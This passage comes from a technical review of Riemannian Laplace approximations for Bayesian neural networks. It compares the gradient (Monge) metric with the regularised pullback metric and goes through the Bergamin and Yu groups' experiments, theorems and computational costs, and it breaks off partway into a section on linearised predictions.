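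where $\mathrm{Log}_\mu$ is the logarithmic map at the centre $\mu$. The density falls with geodesic distance from $\mu$, at a rate set by $\lambda$. Chacón and Meilán-Vila (2024), in *A note on the geodesic normal distribution on the sphere*, observe that a version with different spreads in different directions depends on the tangent space at the centre. Network posteriors are of this kind, with some directions far wider than others.

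Sending Gaussian velocities through the exponential map gives a slightly different distribution from Hauberg's. On an ordinary sphere, Hauberg's density corresponds to a Gaussian density over velocities multiplied by $\sin\lVert v\rVert/\lVert v\rVert$, because the exponential map shrinks areas away from $\mu$. A quarter of the way round the sphere, this factor is 0.64. The 2023 method draws from the Gaussian without this factor, which makes sampling easy. *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* (2025) defines this construction for general probability distributions and calls it a Riemannian Gaussian approximation.

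Hartmann, Girolami and Klami (2022), in *Lagrangian Manifold Monte Carlo on Monge Patches*, introduced the metric itself, for Markov-chain sampling. They wanted the benefits of the Fisher metric without having to invert a new matrix at every step. Their map sends $\theta$ to $(\theta, s\log p(\theta))$, where $p$ is the target density and $s$ is a scale they can adjust. The resulting metric, which they named the Monge metric, is

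$$I + s^2\,\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top.$$

The metric's determinant is $1 + s^2\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2$, and a sampling step takes on the order of $D^2$ operations instead of $D^3$. Bergamin and colleagues in effect set $s = 1$, although their June 2023 preprint does not cite this work.

Hartmann and colleagues found that very small scales often worked best and that the optimum depended on the data. In three logistic-regression problems with 14 to 22 parameters, they used $s = 0.01$, which multiplies the gradient term by 0.0001. They measured effective samples per second, the rate at which a chain produces the equivalent of independent draws, for the parameter where this rate was lowest. Their sampler reached 441 on heart-disease data and 194 on German credit data, compared with 164 and 68 with the Fisher metric. On Australian credit data it reached only 24, compared with 96 with the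 Fisher metric.

If $p$ is the likelihood, averaging the Monge metric over targets drawn from the model gives $I + s^2F$, where $F$ is the Fisher information. A single dataset supplies only one outer product, that of the total gradient. This product is zero at a maximum-likelihood estimate, while $F$ generally is not. The Monge metric is still used in sampling. *Geodesic Slice Sampler for Multimodal Distributions with Strong Curvature* (2025) lists it beside Fisher information as a way to give the sampler geometric information about its target.

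### Linearised and mini-batch versions

Bergamin and colleagues also tested a linearised version, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around $\theta_*$, both in the loss that defines the metric and in the predictions. For Gaussian regression, the linearised loss is quadratic, so its Hessian is constant and the geodesic equation simplifies. However, this loss can rise steeply as soon as the weights move away from $\theta_*$. The geodesics then stay close to $\theta_*$, and the samples make nearly the same predictions as the MAP network.

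The computation needed for each evaluation of the geodesic equation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, $N$. The mini-batch version reduces it by computing the loss on $B$ random examples and multiplying it by $N/B$, though the covariance $\Sigma$ still uses all the data. Using a new batch for each sample also makes the samples follow different loss surfaces, which adds variation that the linearised version otherwise lacks.

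Using a batch also changes the geometry at the starting point. The full loss has zero gradient at $\theta_*$, but the batch loss generally does not. Reversing $v$ leaves the initial acceleration unchanged. If the batch loss curves upwards along $v$, the geodesics for $v$ and $-v$ both bend towards lower batch loss, which shifts the samples in that direction. The bound on the rise of the full loss also no longer applies.

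### Regression, with and without a gap

The first experiment used 200 points of one-dimensional regression data, 150 of them for training. It tested two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 15 tanh units (46 weights) and one with two layers of 10 (141 weights). Bergamin and colleagues present the results as plots. Ordinary sampled Laplace produced functions that missed the data because of how those samples change the outputs. Functions from the Riemannian version followed the data when the authors had tuned the prior. An extremely degenerate Hessian still caused problems because it made the initial velocities huge.

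They then removed the training points between 1.5 and 3 to see whether uncertainty would grow in the gap. With the Riemannian version, it grew for both networks. The linearised Riemannian version behaved like linearised Laplace in the smaller network. In the larger one, it found weights that lowered the linearised loss but lay far from the MAP estimate, and its uncertainty no longer covered the data. Using mini-batches reduced this problem.

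Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten hidden units and reported numerical results. Compared with sampled Laplace, the gradient-metric version lowered the negative log-likelihood from 3.02 to 0.19 with the full range of inputs, and from 3.17 to 1.03 with the gap. But its mean squared error in the gap was higher, at 1.65 against 1.37, with large differences between runs.

### Small classification problems

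The banana dataset has two inputs and two classes that curve around each other. Bergamin and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 16 tanh units and drew 100 samples for each method. The table gives negative log-likelihoods averaged over five runs, with the prior precision either tuned by marginal likelihood or left alone:

| Method | Prior tuned | Prior not tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.333 | 0.333 |
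| Sampled Laplace | 0.678 | 0.700 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.325 | 0.403 |
| Riemannian | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| Riemannian, mini-batches | 0.286 | 0.294 |
| Linearised Riemannian | 0.415 | 0.884 |
| Linearised Riemannian, mini-batches | 0.298 | 0.352 |

Sampled Laplace did about as well as giving both classes equal probability, which scores 0.69. The Riemannian version needed neither linearisation nor a tuned prior. Adding linearisation made it worse, though using mini-batches recovered most of the difference. On a second artificial dataset, with five classes arranged like the blades of a pinwheel, both ordinary and linearised Laplace gave uncertain predictions even in regions with training data. The Riemannian versions gave confident predictions there, though tuning the prior also made their predictions somewhat more confident far from the data.

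Six small datasets from the UCI repository gave the broadest comparison. The networks had one layer of 50 tanh units, and each method used 30 samples. These are the negative log-likelihoods with a tuned prior, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | MAP | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Riemannian | Linearised Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.975 | 1.209 | 0.875 | 0.454 | 0.494 |
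| Glass | 2.084 | 1.737 | 1.365 | 1.047 | 1.359 |
| Ionosphere | 1.032 | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.344 | 0.625 |
| Waveform | 1.076 | 0.888 | 0.640 | 0.459 | 0.575 |
| Australian | 1.306 | 0.684 | 0.570 | 0.541 | 0.833 |
| Breast cancer | 0.225 | 0.594 | 0.327 | 0.176 | 0.202 |

The Riemannian version has the best average in every row. Its lead over the runner-up is clear on the ionosphere data but within the standard errors on the vehicle, Australian and breast-cancer data. It also has higher accuracy than the MAP network on all six datasets.

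Turning off prior tuning made linearised Laplace worse on all six datasets, but improved the Riemannian version on four and the linearised Riemannian version on all six. A prior tuned to maximise the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood therefore does not necessarily work well for geodesic samples, even though they start from the same Gaussian.

The Riemannian method did not have the lowest calibration error on every dataset, although Bergamin and colleagues say it beat all the others on that measure too. On the glass data, sampled Laplace had an expected calibration error of 11.8 per cent, against 17.1 for the Riemannian version. But sampled Laplace was only 26 per cent accurate, against 67.5 for the Riemannian version, so its lower calibration error was no advantage in practice.

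### Image classification

For images, Bergamin and colleagues chose a small network because the number of weights was a main obstacle for their solver. It had two convolutional layers with four channels each, then three fully connected layers, for about 1,800 weights in all if each pooling layer halves the image's width and height. They trained it on 5,000 images from MNIST or from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, and tested it on 8,000. Each method used 25 samples, and the results are averages over three runs. With a tuned prior:

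| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 95.0% | 0.167 | 79.9% | 0.541 |
| Sampled Laplace | 88.7% | 0.871 | 74.9% | 1.026 |
| Linearised Laplace | 94.9% | 0.204 | 79.9% | 0.549 |
| Riemannian | 96.7% | 0.115 | 83.3% | 0.472 |
| Riemannian, mini-batches | 95.7% | 0.170 | 81.7% | 0.525 |
| Linearised Riemannian | 95.4% | 0.149 | 81.3% | 0.521 |

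The mini-batches contained 1,000 images each. Mini-batching helped the linearised version on the banana data, but here it removed nearly all of the Riemannian version's advantage over the MAP network in negative log-likelihood.

The gain in accuracy may come from averaging over several networks, which often improves accuracy. Training may also have stopped before reaching a minimum, in which case some geodesics could end at weights with a lower loss than the supposed MAP estimate. Bergamin and colleagues expect samples with "similar or even better loss", but no nearby weights can have a better loss than an exact minimum. Training the MAP network for longer would help separate the two explanations.

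The linearised Riemannian version had the lowest calibration error on both datasets, at 0.7 and 1.6 per cent. The ordinary Riemannian version had errors of 2.5 and 3.1 per cent, higher than the MAP network's 1.1 and 1.7 per cent.

Without prior tuning, sampled Laplace fell to 8 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 10 per cent on FashionMNIST, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The Riemannian version still reached 96.2 and 82.7 per cent. Its negative log-likelihood on MNIST rose from 0.115 with tuning to 0.177 without it, slightly worse than the MAP network's. The method is therefore much less sensitive to the prior than sampled Laplace, but the paper's description of its performance as similar with and without tuning is too generous in this case.

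The last experiment tested whether uncertainty could identify images from unfamiliar datasets. For networks trained on MNIST with a tuned prior, the Riemannian version had an AUROC of 0.917 on both FashionMNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and 0.953 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Linearised Laplace scored 0.854, 0.888 and 0.921, respectively. For networks trained on FashionMNIST, the Riemannian version was best with a tuned prior, but linearised Laplace was clearly better without tuning, scoring 0.907 against 0.794 on EMNIST.

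These comparisons leave out ensembles of separately trained networks and Laplace approximations for the last layer alone, both of which are strong competitors. Bergamin and colleagues describe the last-layer approach as the only current method competitive with ensembles. Their results show that their method improves on other Laplace approximations of all the weights, in networks of at most a few thousand weights.

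### The cost of solving for each sample

The method's main limitation, according to the paper, is the computation needed to integrate the differential equation. Each evaluation requires a pass through the training data, and larger networks need more solver steps. The researchers used a standard adaptive Runge–Kutta solver from SciPy with default tolerances, and expected a purpose-built one to be considerably faster. The equation also contains the Hessian, so they used only smooth activations such as tanh.

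Yu and colleagues measured how much computation this can take. For a regression network with only 31 weights, one sample took about 6,700 evaluations and 34 seconds, although samples can run in parallel. The number of evaluations also depended on the units of the inputs. In logistic regression on the Australian credit data, one sample took about 50 evaluations with standardised inputs and about 18,500 with the raw values. Inputs with very different scales make the loss far steeper in some weights than in others, while the identity matrix in the gradient metric counts a unit change in every weight equally.

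## Using the output-based metric instead: the correction of 2023 and 2024

Samples drawn with the gradient metric lie too close to the MAP estimate, even when the posterior is Gaussian and the ordinary Laplace approximation is therefore exact. Yu and colleagues raised this objection at AISTATS 2024 and proposed two remedies. One adjusts the starting velocities, and the other replaces the gradient metric with the regularised pullback metric, $G(\theta) + \alpha I$.

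### Why the samples fall short

Under the gradient metric, geodesic speed is conserved, so $\lVert\dot\gamma\rVert^2 + (d\mathcal{L}/dt)^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2$. This limits how fast the loss can rise, but it also means that the weights move more slowly than their initial Euclidean speed whenever the loss is changing. After one unit of time, they have usually travelled less than $\lVert v\rVert$, the distance of an ordinary Laplace sample from the MAP estimate.

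For a standard Gaussian posterior over one weight, the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the metric is $1 + \theta^2$. A geodesic from 0 therefore satisfies $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}\;\dot\theta = v$, and integrating over one unit of time gives an equation for its endpoint:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\theta\sqrt{1+\theta^2} + \operatorname{arsinh}\theta\right] = v.$$

A velocity of 1 leads to an endpoint of 0.89, a velocity of 2 to 1.53 and a velocity of 3 to 2.02. Exact samples would require endpoints of 1, 2 and 3. The central 95 per cent of the samples lie within 1.51 of zero instead of 1.96, and that narrower interval contains only about 87 per cent of the true posterior.

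The shortfall grows with the number of weights. For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, the geodesics from the centre are straight lines, and the same equation holds with distance from the centre in place of $\theta$ and $\lVert v\rVert$ in place of $v$. Most exact samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$, where the loss is steep. With 10 weights, a velocity of length 3.16 reaches a distance of 2.09. With 100 weights, a velocity of length 10 reaches 4.17, and with 10,000 weights, one of length 100 reaches 14. Yu and colleagues simulated Gaussians with 1 to 10 dimensions and found that the error in the first coordinate increased with the dimension throughout that range.

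More data also makes the problem worse. Suppose the posterior over one weight, given $N$ data points, is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. A velocity of one posterior standard deviation moves the weight by only 0.42 standard deviations when $N = 100$, and by 0.14 when $N = 10{,}000$. The ordinary Laplace approximation becomes exact as $N$ grows.

Hartmann and colleagues included an adjustable scale $s$ on the gradient term when they introduced the metric. With $s = 0.1$, a velocity of 2 reaches 1.99 in the standard Gaussian example, so the bias nearly disappears. But a smaller scale also makes the paths bend less, which defeats the purpose of using a metric. Yu and colleagues expect the method to need some such scaling and call the choice of scale an open problem.

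### Correcting the velocities with a logarithmic map

The first remedy keeps the gradient metric and lengthens the velocities to compensate for the slowing. It uses two metrics of the same form, one built from the true posterior and the other from its Gaussian approximation:

1. Draw a point $\bar\theta$ from the ordinary Laplace approximation.
2. Under the Gaussian's gradient metric, find the starting velocity of the geodesic from $\theta_*$ to $\bar\theta$. This is the logarithmic map.
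3. Follow the geodesic with this velocity under the posterior's gradient metric, and keep the endpoint.

In the one-weight example, reaching 2 takes a starting velocity of 2.96. If the posterior is Gaussian, the two metrics are identical, so step 3 reverses step 2 and the sample correctly ends at 2. If the posterior is not Gaussian, the endpoint differs from $\bar\theta$ and the method is no longer exact, but Yu and colleagues found that it could still reduce the underestimation of uncertainty.

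The logarithmic map requires more computation than the exponential map because the starting velocity is unknown. The solver has to find a whole path that satisfies the geodesic equation and joins two given endpoints. In some experiments, the corrected velocities made the final geodesics easier to compute, which offset part of the extra work.

### A metric borrowed from Markov-chain sampling

The second remedy has a longer history. *Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Girolami, Calderhead and Chin, 2009) used the Fisher information plus the prior precision as a metric for logistic regression. *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods* (Girolami and Calderhead, 2011) generalized this to the expected Fisher information plus the negative Hessian of the log-prior. For a network with a Gaussian prior, this is $G(\theta) + \alpha I$.

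Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current weights as the position of a particle that moves over the loss surface. At each step, it gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion for a while, and accepts or rejects the new position. The ordinary version uses one fixed mass matrix, which the user has to tune. The Riemannian version uses the metric at the current position as the mass matrix, so the particle automatically takes short steps in directions that the data determine well and long steps in the others.

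On the Australian credit data, the widest posterior standard deviation is about 6,400 times the narrowest. In experiments by Girolami and colleagues, ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not converge on this data, while their sampler produced an effectively independent sample every 0.017 seconds. Their sampler's advantage was smallest on the German credit data, which had the most coefficients (25) and examples (1,000). They attributed the smaller advantage to the computation needed to handle a dense matrix, which is also the main obstacle to using the metric for networks.

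The Riemannian sampler draws momenta with covariance $G + \alpha I$, so its velocities have covariance $(G + \alpha I)^{-1}$. Yu and colleagues can use the same distribution of velocities at the MAP estimate, but their samples all start from that point and follow geodesics, with no force from the loss and no accept–reject step. In a Markov chain, that step corrects the errors of a poor proposal. Barp, Briol and colleagues explain in *Geometry and Dynamics for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2017) that the chain converges to the right distribution under mild conditions on the proposals, although its efficiency depends heavily on which proposals are used. Girolami and Calderhead could therefore tell practitioners that they were completely free to choose the metric. A Riemannian Laplace approximation has no such correction, so a badly chosen metric gives samples from the wrong distribution, however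 many one draws.

For a network with one output and Gaussian noise, the geodesic equation under the new metric is

$$\ddot\gamma = -\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J + \alpha I\right)^{-1}\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top a, \qquad a_n = \dot\gamma^\top\,\nabla^2_\theta f(\gamma, x_n)\,\dot\gamma.$$

The vector $a$ contains the accelerations that the training outputs would have if the weights moved in a straight line. When the weights accelerate, the outputs' acceleration becomes $a + J\ddot\gamma$. The equation chooses the $\ddot\gamma$ that minimises

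$$\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\lVert a + J\ddot\gamma\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\ddot\gamma\rVert^2,$$

which is a ridge regression. The weights bend their path to cancel as much of the outputs' acceleration as they can, and the prior precision penalises sharp bends. Under the gradient metric, by contrast, the path can bend only along the loss gradient.

### Three exactness theorems

Yu and colleagues prove three results about the new approximation:

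1. With a Gaussian or uniform prior and a Gaussian likelihood of fixed covariance, the metric is constant.
2. If the posterior becomes Gaussian as the amount of data grows without limit, the approximation becomes exact. This requires a likelihood that can be parameterised so that its observed and expected Fisher information coincide, as in exponential families.
3. The approximation is exact for models whose posterior is a Gaussian in different coordinates, if the prior transforms consistently between coordinates and the geodesics start from a particular point, the Hausdorff MAP.

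The first theorem is stated too broadly. Its proof assumes that the mean of the Gaussian is the parameter itself. The argument extends to means that are linear in the parameters, but not to networks, whose Jacobians change with the weights. For linear models, the method coincides with the ordinary Laplace approximation, which is already exact.

The second theorem holds because paths straighten as the posterior narrows. With $N$ observations, the posterior's width and the typical velocity are both of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The pullback metric grows in proportion to $N$, but constant factors cancel in the Christoffel symbols, so the acceleration is of order $\lVert v\rVert^2$, or $1/N$. The bend therefore becomes negligible relative to the posterior's width.

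This theorem assumes that the posterior becomes Gaussian, which standard theory does not guarantee for networks because they are not identifiable. A method that starts from one MAP estimate covers only one of the posterior's many equivalent peaks, but this alone would do little harm because those peaks all give the same predictions. However, if a network has more hidden units than the true function requires, the posterior can concentrate around weights where the Jacobian loses rank, and it need not become Gaussian there even with unlimited data.

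For the third theorem, suppose that $\psi$ has a Gaussian distribution with covariance $S$, and that $\theta$ is a smooth, invertible function of $\psi$. In the $\psi$ coordinates, the metric $S^{-1}$ is constant, so Gaussian velocities and straight paths reproduce the distribution exactly. Rewriting the metric and the velocities in the $\theta$ coordinates makes the paths look curved but does not change where they end. Betancourt (2019), in *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics*, proves a related result for Markov chains: changing the coordinates of the target but not the algorithm has the same effect as changing the metric.

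Yu and colleagues demonstrate the theorem on a wavy "squiggle" distribution, with $\theta_1 = \psi_1$ and $\theta_2 = \psi_2 - \sin(1.5\,\psi_1)$. Here the exponential map from the origin has a closed form,

$$\mathrm{Exp}_0(v) = \left(v_1,\; v_2 + 1.5\,v_1 - \sin(1.5\,v_1)\right),$$

and the samples follow the target exactly. Samples from the gradient metric were too narrow everywhere and took about 75 evaluations of the geodesic equation each, compared with 32.

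The theorem's main restriction is on the metric, which must come from the change of coordinates that makes the density Gaussian. Yu and colleagues knew that change for the squiggle and built the metric from it, but nobody knows it for a network. The required metric is also constant in the coordinates where the density is Gaussian, so it has zero curvature, whereas a network's pullback metric is usually curved. The assumption about the density's shape excludes very little, because almost any smooth, positive density is Gaussian in some coordinates.

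The prior causes another problem. Yu and colleagues name the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det G}$, as the consistent prior, but networks nearly always have Gaussian priors. The term $\alpha I$, the negative Hessian of a Gaussian log-prior, does not generally keep its form when coordinates change, so the regularised metric lacks the consistency that the proof uses. Without that term, however, the metric of a large network is degenerate, as Roy and colleagues stress.

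A separate theorem shows that each other weight vector is connected to the MAP estimate by a length-minimising geodesic, so every region can be reached. The proof assumes that geodesics never reach infinity in finite time, which is true here because every eigenvalue of the metric is at least $\alpha$. The theorem does not guarantee that samples reach each region with the right frequency.

### The Hausdorff MAP

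The location of a density's peak depends on the coordinates. Suppose $\log\theta$ has a standard normal distribution. The density of $\log\theta$ peaks at 0, which corresponds to $\theta = 1$, but the density of $\theta$ peaks at 0.37. A coordinate change stretches some regions and compresses others, and the density rises in the compressed regions.

The Hausdorff MAP removes this dependence by maximising

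$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{data})}{\sqrt{\det G(\theta)}},$$

with the chosen metric in place of $G$. This is the density per unit of volume as measured by the metric. In the example, the appropriate metric is $1/\theta^2$, whose square root is $1/\theta$, and the adjusted density peaks at $\theta = 1$ whichever coordinates one uses.

Starting from the wrong peak can make an otherwise exact method inaccurate. With the metric $1/\theta^2$, geodesics from $\theta = 1$ with standard normal velocities $v$ end at $e^v$, which has exactly the right distribution. Starting from the ordinary peak at 0.37, with velocities scaled by the Hessian there, multiplies every sample by 0.37, even though the metric and the curvature of its paths are the same.

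The ordinary log-posterior can have a non-zero gradient at the Hausdorff MAP, which appears to invalidate the Taylor expansion behind the Laplace approximation. Yu and colleagues resolve this with normal coordinates, in which the metric at the chosen point is the identity and its first derivatives are zero. In these coordinates, the volume correction has zero gradient at that point, so the log-posterior does too. Yu and colleagues use the metric, instead of the negative Hessian, as the precision of the velocities.

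The logistic-regression and network experiments used the ordinary MAP estimate. Maximising the adjusted density for a large network would require computing the determinant of a $D \times D$ matrix throughout training.

### The banana distribution

A two-parameter model shows how much the metric and the starting point each contribute. Bornn, Cornebise and Peters (2010), in *Discussion of "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, proposed the model as a test for Girolami and Calderhead's Riemannian sampler. The observations are Gaussian with mean $\theta_1 + \theta_2^2$, so every pair of parameters on a curve $\theta_1 + \theta_2^2 = c$ gives them the same likelihood. Only the prior distinguishes between points on the same curve, and the posterior is a thin, curved ridge. Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo bounced back and forth across this ridge, while the Riemannian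 sampler followed it.

Yu and colleagues used 100 observations and a standard deviation of 2 for both the noise and the prior. The mean has the Jacobian $(1, 2\theta_2)$, so the regularised metric is

$$25\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\theta_2 \\ 2\theta_2 & 4\theta_2^2 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25\,I.$$

At $\theta_2 = 1$, the eigenvalues are 125.25 in the direction $(1, 2)$, which changes the mean, and 0.25 in the direction $(2, -1)$, which runs along the ridge. The 0.25 comes from the prior alone, so without the prior the metric would be degenerate along the ridge. The matrix varies with $\theta_2$ even though the prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, so the banana is a counterexample to the first theorem as literally worded.

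If the observations average exactly 1.25, the posterior has two peaks, at about $(0.5, 0.86)$ and $(0.5, -0.86)$. The Hausdorff MAP lies midway between them along the ridge, at about $(1.24, 0)$, where the ordinary density is only 7 per cent lower than at the peaks. A typical velocity along the ridge from there is $(0, 2)$, and a straight step with this velocity raises the mean by 4 and the loss by about 199. The geodesic with the same starting velocity curves to about $(-0.2, 1.2)$ and changes the mean by less than 0.02.

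The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the NUTS samples, and the average number of evaluations of the geodesic equation for each sample:

| Method | Distance, ordinary MAP | Evaluations | Distance, Hausdorff MAP | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace | 1.434 | – | 1.386 | – |
| Gradient metric | 0.811 | 70 | 0.341 | 51 |
| Gradient metric with logarithmic map | 0.788 | 70 | 0.208 | 60 |
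| Regularised pullback metric | 0.791 | 25 | 0.143 | 33 |

The three Riemannian methods are almost equally accurate when they start from the ordinary MAP estimate. Starting from the Hausdorff MAP instead helps the gradient metric far more than switching metrics does, and the pullback metric has a clear advantage only from that starting point. The network experiments start from the ordinary MAP estimate, so they do not benefit from this improvement.

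The Riemannian sampler solves an equation by repeated substitution at each step. Bornn and colleagues also noticed that this failed more often when the steps were long or the data identified the parameters less well. The Laplace version uses a different solver, but it too depends on a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue can come entirely from the prior.

### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, Yu and colleagues reused the five datasets from the 2009 sampling experiments, with a prior variance of 100. The metric equals the negative Hessian of the log-posterior in this model, so all the methods start from the same Gaussian. The researchers ran each method on standardised inputs, rescaled to have equal spread, and on the raw values. The distances are again from NUTS samples:

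| Data | Ordinary Laplace | Gradient metric | With logarithmic map | Pullback metric | Evaluations, gradient | Evaluations, pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripley, standardised | 0.106 | 0.236 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 30 | 12 |
| Pima, standardised | 0.149 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 42 | 12 |
| Heart, standardised | 0.529 | 0.649 | 1.154 | 0.514 | 40 | 13 |
| Australian, standardised | 0.441 | 0.522 | 0.745 | 0.417 | 52 | 18 |
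| German, standardised | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.676 | 0.387 | 58 | 14 |
| Ripley, raw | 0.437 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 0.247 | 30 | 13 |
| Pima, raw | 0.210 | 0.294 | 0.216 | 0.112 | 5,633 | 15 |
| Heart, raw | 0.842 | 0.960 | 0.898 | 0.644 | 7,868 | 18 |
| Australian, raw | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.467 | 0.378 | 18,514 | 18 |
| German, raw | 0.846 | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.823 | 3,546 | 18 |

The pullback metric has the smallest distance in every row, and the gradient metric is worse than using no metric, though only barely on the raw Australian data. These posteriors are close enough to Gaussian for the gradient metric's shortfall to outweigh any benefit from its curved paths. The logarithmic map removes that shortfall for exact Gaussians, but here it gave worse results than ordinary Laplace throughout.

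Some of the pullback metric's gains are tiny, such as the drop in Wasserstein distance from 0.388 to 0.387 on the standardised German data. Even two finite sets of samples from the same distribution have a positive Wasserstein distance, which tends to be larger in higher dimensions, so part of the remaining distance may be sampling noise that no approximation could remove. The gains are much clearer on the Ripley data and the raw Pima data.

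The evaluation counts show that units affect the two metrics differently. Multiplying an input by 1,000 divides the corresponding weight by 1,000, and the pullback metric changes to compensate. The gradient metric's identity matrix does not adjust, and neither does the pullback metric's small prior term. One sample for the raw Australian data took 6.2 seconds with the gradient metric and 0.008 seconds with the pullback metric, even though the pullback metric requires solving a linear system at every evaluation.

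Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the Fisher information with the empirical Fisher, which uses the observed targets. It worked about as well on the banana example, but on the raw heart data its distance was 0.942, worse than the 0.842 for ordinary Laplace, and they did not pursue it.

### A network with 31 weights

The network experiment used the one-dimensional regression data from Bergamin and colleagues' study and a smaller network, with ten tanh units. The researchers drew 500 samples for each method and repeated the experiment five times. They gave NUTS the same prior precision and noise level as the approximations. The table reports the mean squared error (MSE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL), first for complete training data and then for data with the same gap as in that study:

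| Method | MSE, complete | NLL, complete | MSE, gap | NLL, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace, sampled | 2.235 | 3.020 | 1.365 | 3.171 |
| Gradient metric | 0.200 | 0.193 | 1.646 | 1.031 |
| Gradient metric with logarithmic map | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.270 | 1.122 |
| Pullback metric | 0.072 | 0.121 | 0.564 | 1.063 |
| NUTS | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.394 | 0.872 |

With complete data, the pullback metric practically matched the long Markov chains on both measures. It took 243 evaluations and 0.8 seconds per sample, compared with 6,678 evaluations and 34 seconds for the gradient metric. It was also more stable. The other two Riemannian methods occasionally produced extreme samples that shifted even the average prediction, while the pullback metric produced two minor outliers in one of ten runs.

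When the training data have a gap, the pullback metric is best on neither squared error nor negative log-likelihood. The logarithmic-map version has the lowest squared error, and the plain gradient metric has the lowest negative log-likelihood among the approximations. Yu and colleagues call the pullback metric "in general the best approximation", but that description fits the results on the complete data better than the results with the gap. The gap results matter because a good posterior should be most useful where training data are missing.

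The gradient metric's predictions were too spread out in this experiment, although the bias argument implies that its samples should lie too close to the MAP estimate. Both can be true because the argument concerns distance in weight space, and a few badly placed weight vectors can make predictions vary widely without being far from that estimate.

Standardising the data changed the picture. The three Riemannian methods and NUTS were then nearly indistinguishable on the complete data, with squared errors between 0.071 and 0.073. With the gap, they differed:

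| Method, standardised data with gap | MSE | NLL | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace, sampled | 1.497 | 2.659 | – |
| Gradient metric | 0.149 | 0.599 | 2,110 |
| Gradient metric with logarithmic map | 0.107 | 0.706 | 1,415 |
| Pullback metric | 0.122 | 0.805 | 89 |
| NUTS | 0.093 | 0.684 | – |

The gradient metric now has a better negative log-likelihood than NUTS, and its predictions are too narrow, as expected from the bias argument. The better score does not mean that it approximates the posterior better, because narrow predictions score well if the average prediction happens to be right on the held-out points. The logarithmic-map version is closest to NUTS on both measures, and the pullback metric is the furthest from NUTS in negative log-likelihood among the three Riemannian methods. Much of the pullback metric's advantage in accuracy on the original data may therefore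 reflect poor scaling, which users can often fix before training. The pullback metric still needs far fewer evaluations.

### The cost for larger networks

With the output-based metric, unlike the gradient metric, each evaluation of the geodesic equation requires solving a $D \times D$ linear system, where $D$ is the number of weights. This takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the work per evaluation by eight. Drawing $S$ samples with $T$ evaluations each takes on the order of $S\,T\,D^3$ operations.

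For small networks, needing fewer evaluations more than makes up for this. With 31 weights, even a single evaluation was slightly faster under the pullback metric, at about 3 milliseconds against 5. Yu and colleagues then timed networks with two hidden layers on artificial data and found that the pullback metric could still be faster with around 1,000 weights. It was no longer faster with many training examples, because their code computed a separate gradient for each one. They suggest using mini-batches to fix this. The experiment measured only running time, so the evidence for the metric's accuracy in networks comes from the model with 31 weights.

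With a million weights, one evaluation would take around $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. When a network has fewer training outputs than weights, the Woodbury identity reduces the size of the linear system to the number of outputs, but this helps little with a large dataset. Yu and colleagues propose approximations of the Fisher information that need less computation, such as block structures built from small factors, or an exact version computed on a subset of the data. Both would change the geometry, as treating layers separately did in the two-weight ReLU network.

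They recommend using the pullback metric for small and medium-sized problems and, for now, keeping the gradient metric for large ones, "despite the bias". *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* likewise uses the gradient metric for image-generating models and describes the Fisher metric as less efficient. The Fisher metric is less efficient for a single evaluation in a large network, but it produced each sample faster in all the small problems that Yu and colleagues timed.

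## Same function, different weights: why Laplace approximations underfit, and a diffusion that follows the metric (2021 to 2024)

The Riemannian methods of 2023 improve the sampled Laplace approximation by moving its samples along curved paths. Linearisation, which requires less computation, leaves the samples where they are and makes predictions with the network's first-order expansion instead of the network itself. This usually makes the predictions much better, even though it adds another approximation. One explanation is that the Gauss–Newton matrix already assumes a linear model, and another involves the null space of the pullback metric.

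### A cruder prediction that fits better

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the sampled and linearised predictives on nine regression datasets. For networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, linearisation lowered the negative log-likelihood from 3.63 to 0.92 on the yacht data and from 2.67 to 0.65 on the energy data. Both predictives scored 2.79 on the protein data. Foong and colleagues called the improvement surprising and left the sampled version out of one plot because its error bars filled the figure.

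They also trained networks on the outer two thirds of the data along each input and tested them on the middle third. Linearisation usually helped there too, but not always. On the naval data, with one hidden layer, the linearised predictive had a negative log-likelihood of 15.66, against −2.20 for the sampled one. (The value can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1.)

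Immer and colleagues extended the comparison to classification, tuning the prior precision separately for each method. The linearised predictive had the lower negative log-likelihood on all eight of their small datasets. On one set of handwritten digits, it scored 0.250 and the sampled predictive 0.875, although the MAP network scored 0.094. The gap was widest for image classification with convolutional networks:

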